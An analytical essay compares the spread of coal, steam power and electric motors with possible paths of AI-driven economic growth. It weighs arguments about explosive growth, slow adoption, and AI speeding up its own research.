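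Suppose a new factory takes two years to plan and four to build. Instant planning would cut the total from six years to four. If the better planners also found a design that takes two years to build, the total would fall to two. Besiroglu and Erdil are right that gains from faster planning soon run out. Mowshowitz relies on gains from easing physical constraints, such as construction time, but doesn't estimate how large they would be. Horsepower produced gains of this kind when steam pumps drained deeper coal mines and locomotives carried the coal away, so the comparison is less favourable to Besiroglu than it first appears.

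The two sides are also closer than their language suggests. Besiroglu said that if AI as capable as people arrived by 2027, a software-driven explosion would be quite likely, because AI would have got that far without a very large increase in compute. Mowshowitz concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about how much of future progress will have to come from compute rather than better algorithms. Although Besiroglu and Erdil dislike the term "intelligence explosion", they expect AI eventually to make the economy grow by 30 percent a year or more. They argue that this will require labour, machines, data and technology to grow together.

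### Replacing land, replacing labour

Wrigley's history can also support a forecast of very fast growth. In his account, coal freed Britain from a fixed supply of land. Today's economies depend on a supply of human workers that they can't quickly expand. If AI can replace workers as coal replaced woodland, growth might accelerate again.

The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson recently found evidence for the historical half of this argument. Until about 1600, English wages rose only when the population fell and left fewer workers to share the land. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 percent. In medieval times such growth would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but now they only stagnated. Wages then rose more in 60 years than they had in the previous 200. Land rents stayed fairly flat throughout, although a larger population should have raised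 them by making land scarcer. The economy had evidently come to depend less on land, and coal and steam spread at about the right time to explain the change. Imported food could have had a similar effect on rents, so coal may be only part of the explanation.

Coal could relieve the shortage of land because mining it took up so little land. For AI to relieve a shortage of labour in the same way, making and running it must take little human work. Data centres have few staff, but people also have to build them, make the chips and run the power stations. Suppose all this work employs 1 million people in a country with 30 million workers. If the labour needed per unit of AI stays the same, the industry can grow at most 30-fold, even if it hires every worker. If robots and AI take over nine-tenths of the work, the limit rises to 300-fold.

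Nobody has yet carefully estimated how much labour AI's supply chain uses, or how quickly that amount is falling. Labour's share of income has fallen only slightly so far. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports that the economist William Nordhaus tested for signs of an approaching economic singularity and found that most of the conditions were far from met. Much of the economy is physical, and a singularity would also require machines to do work such as cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers.

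In an earlier interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu extends the argument to invention. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output. Doubling workers and tools roughly doubles output, and the extra researchers also improve technology. Besiroglu cites an estimate that each 1 percent increase in research effort improves technology by 0.3 percent. At that rate, doubling everything would improve technology by 23 percent and multiply output by almost two and a half. If a society uses the extra output to support still more people, growth accelerates.

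This loop weakened when people stopped using higher incomes to raise larger families. Besiroglu thinks AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on chips that run more AI workers. If the argument is right, growth would be explosive but would still depend on hardware, since every additional AI worker needs chips and power.

The historical evidence for the loop is weaker than the theory. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that the model may no longer predict singular growth if researchers estimate a key parameter from more recent data. It also argues that the model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before the Industrial Revolution. The revolution may have been a one-off change from one kind of economy to another rather than part of a smooth acceleration. AI could bring another such change, but extending the old growth curve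 would not predict when.

### Electric motors in factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric motors to explain why computers had not yet made the American economy much more productive. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but motors spread slowly through American factories, and their benefits took decades to appear.

| Year | Share of factory machinery's power from electric motors |
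|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Pethokoukis (2023) writes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* that owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. Many later adopted "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a few machines. The largest gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor.

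David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* why unit drive made such a difference. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

Owners delayed switching to electricity because their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100 a day to run, and an electric one costs $70. Building either kind costs another $50 a day, spread over its life. An owner who needs a new factory will choose electricity, at $120 a day instead of $150. But an owner who already has a steam-powered factory will keep it, because $100 is less than $120. Electricity can therefore be better for decades before most factories use it. Architects and engineers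 also had to learn how to design the new plants, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, as regional power networks grew.

For about three decades before 1919, the output that American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright identify rising wages as a second cause, alongside electric motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 the hourly wage in industry, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Electric motors alone might have produced a smaller or later surge.

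A company that adds AI to its existing routines is somewhat like a factory owner who replaced the engine but kept the shafts. It may have to reorganise its work before it sees large gains. The cost of scrapping old equipment matters less than it did for factories, because a company can usually use a new language model over the internet with the computers it has. The history of the electric motor therefore helps explain why AI's effects might be delayed, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long the delay will last. David's *Computer and Dynamo* warns that the comparison between computers and electricity has many limits if taken literally.

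### Slow transitions

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, argued in 2024 that large technological transitions are usually slow. Steamships and locomotives came about a century after Newcomen's engine, and farmers still ploughed with horses a century after that. Newcomen's engine produced only up-and-down motion, which suited a pump but not a mill, so some early factory owners used steam to pump water uphill to flow back down over a waterwheel. Engines also had to become lighter and burn less fuel, and tractors became common only after engineers developed a different kind of engine.

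New technology can increase demand for what it will later replace. Railways carried goods between cities, but horses still had to take them to farms and houses. The American agricultural census of 1860 noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Similarly, AI may create work for people at first, where it does one part of a job and leaves more of the rest to do.

Crawford expects the transition to AI to take decades, compared with centuries for industry and thousands of years for farming. This guess is based on two earlier transitions, and part of the reasoning is already out of date. In 2024 Crawford could still cite AI's poor ability to plan as one reason for delay, but by 2026 the best models could complete twelve-hour software tasks. AI is overcoming some of its early weaknesses much faster than steam engines did, since engineers took about a century to make them light enough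 for locomotives.

That speed doesn't refute the argument of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials will still take years. They want researchers to ask how regulators could make trials faster, including by using computers to test some effects. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology can be both transformative and "normal", as electricity was.

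### The speed of effects and the speed of progress

Crawford writes mainly about how fast a technology changes the world, which can differ greatly from how fast the technology improves. A hospital might spend five years adopting an AI system whose developer releases a better one every six months. Edison could keep testing filaments while his customers waited for power lines. Slow adoption by hospitals, schools and law firms is therefore weak evidence of how soon a laboratory will train a better model.

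A laboratory can use its own new models at once, without a clinical trial or a sales contract, but it still has to adapt its organisation to them. Narayanan warns against assuming that AI that can do research tasks will speed up research as a whole. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, such as deciding what is worth doing, because nobody can specify it well enough to hand it over to AI.

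Kapoor and colleagues see a similar gap in AI research. They report that expert reviewers rejected papers by leading AI agents on open-ended research questions. But METR concluded that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace, which suggests that the gap doesn't prevent acceleration.

Slow economic effects can also delay AI progress by reducing the money available for it. If a laboratory doubles its spending on compute every year and its customers take five years to reorganise, investors have to fund a 32-fold increase in spending before most of the benefits arrive. Erdil adds that wide use supplies training data. For instance, ChatGPT sometimes has users choose the better of two answers.

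Patel asked whether AI could avoid relying on the rest of the economy by building robot factories in a desert, which would build more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than an explosion in software alone. But chipmaking depends on materials and equipment from many countries, so he doubted that one isolated city could handle the whole process. He still thought a self-sustaining AI industry could be much smaller than the world economy. If so, AI progress could eventually depend less on how fast the rest of the economy adapts.

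### Steam engines did not invent steam engines

All these arguments rely on a handful of cases, and even the number of cases is disputed. Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because so many industries use them. Some lists also include lasers, railways and the factory system. David and Wright worry that history may not be long enough for so many separate revolutions. The cases aren't independent either, since computers run on electricity. According to Kishtainy, computers raised productivity sooner and by more than early steam engines did, which may mean AI will be faster still, but three overlapping cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

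The most important difference is that AI already does part of the research that improves AI. Steam pumps helped to supply their own coal, but people invented every improvement to the steam engine. Kishtainy calls AI a new "method of invention", so AI resembles Mokyr's useful knowledge as well as horsepower.

AI also improves much faster than steam engines did. Engineers took about two centuries to make steam engines fifteen times as efficient. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, AI researchers achieve the same gain in training efficiency in about eighteen months. But AI's contribution to its own research can't explain most of this difference, because Epoch AI's data come largely from models developed with little help from AI. Laboratories also had rapidly growing compute, and thermodynamics limits engines in a way that it doesn't limit algorithms.

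Crawford's reasons for delay don't all apply equally well to AI. Some concern the engine, which was too heavy, too weak and too wasteful. AI may overcome its own technical flaws quickly, especially if it helps with the research. Other delays arose because people had to build railways, redesign factories and train engineers. AI can help plan such work, as Mowshowitz argues, but someone still has to build the chip factory or power station and get it running. The history of steam and electricity gives good reason to expect delays of this second kind, but we can't use it to predict whether they will last three years or thirty.

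The industrial analogy can still suggest what to measure. Productivity in American factories rose most when individual machines got their own motors, so the number of large motors that had replaced steam engines was a poor guide to future gains. Similarly, the number of organisations that have redesigned their work around AI may be a better guide to how soon it will change the economy than the number that have bought access to it. For the growth of AI itself, the land analogy suggests measuring how much human labour it takes to make and power each additional chip.
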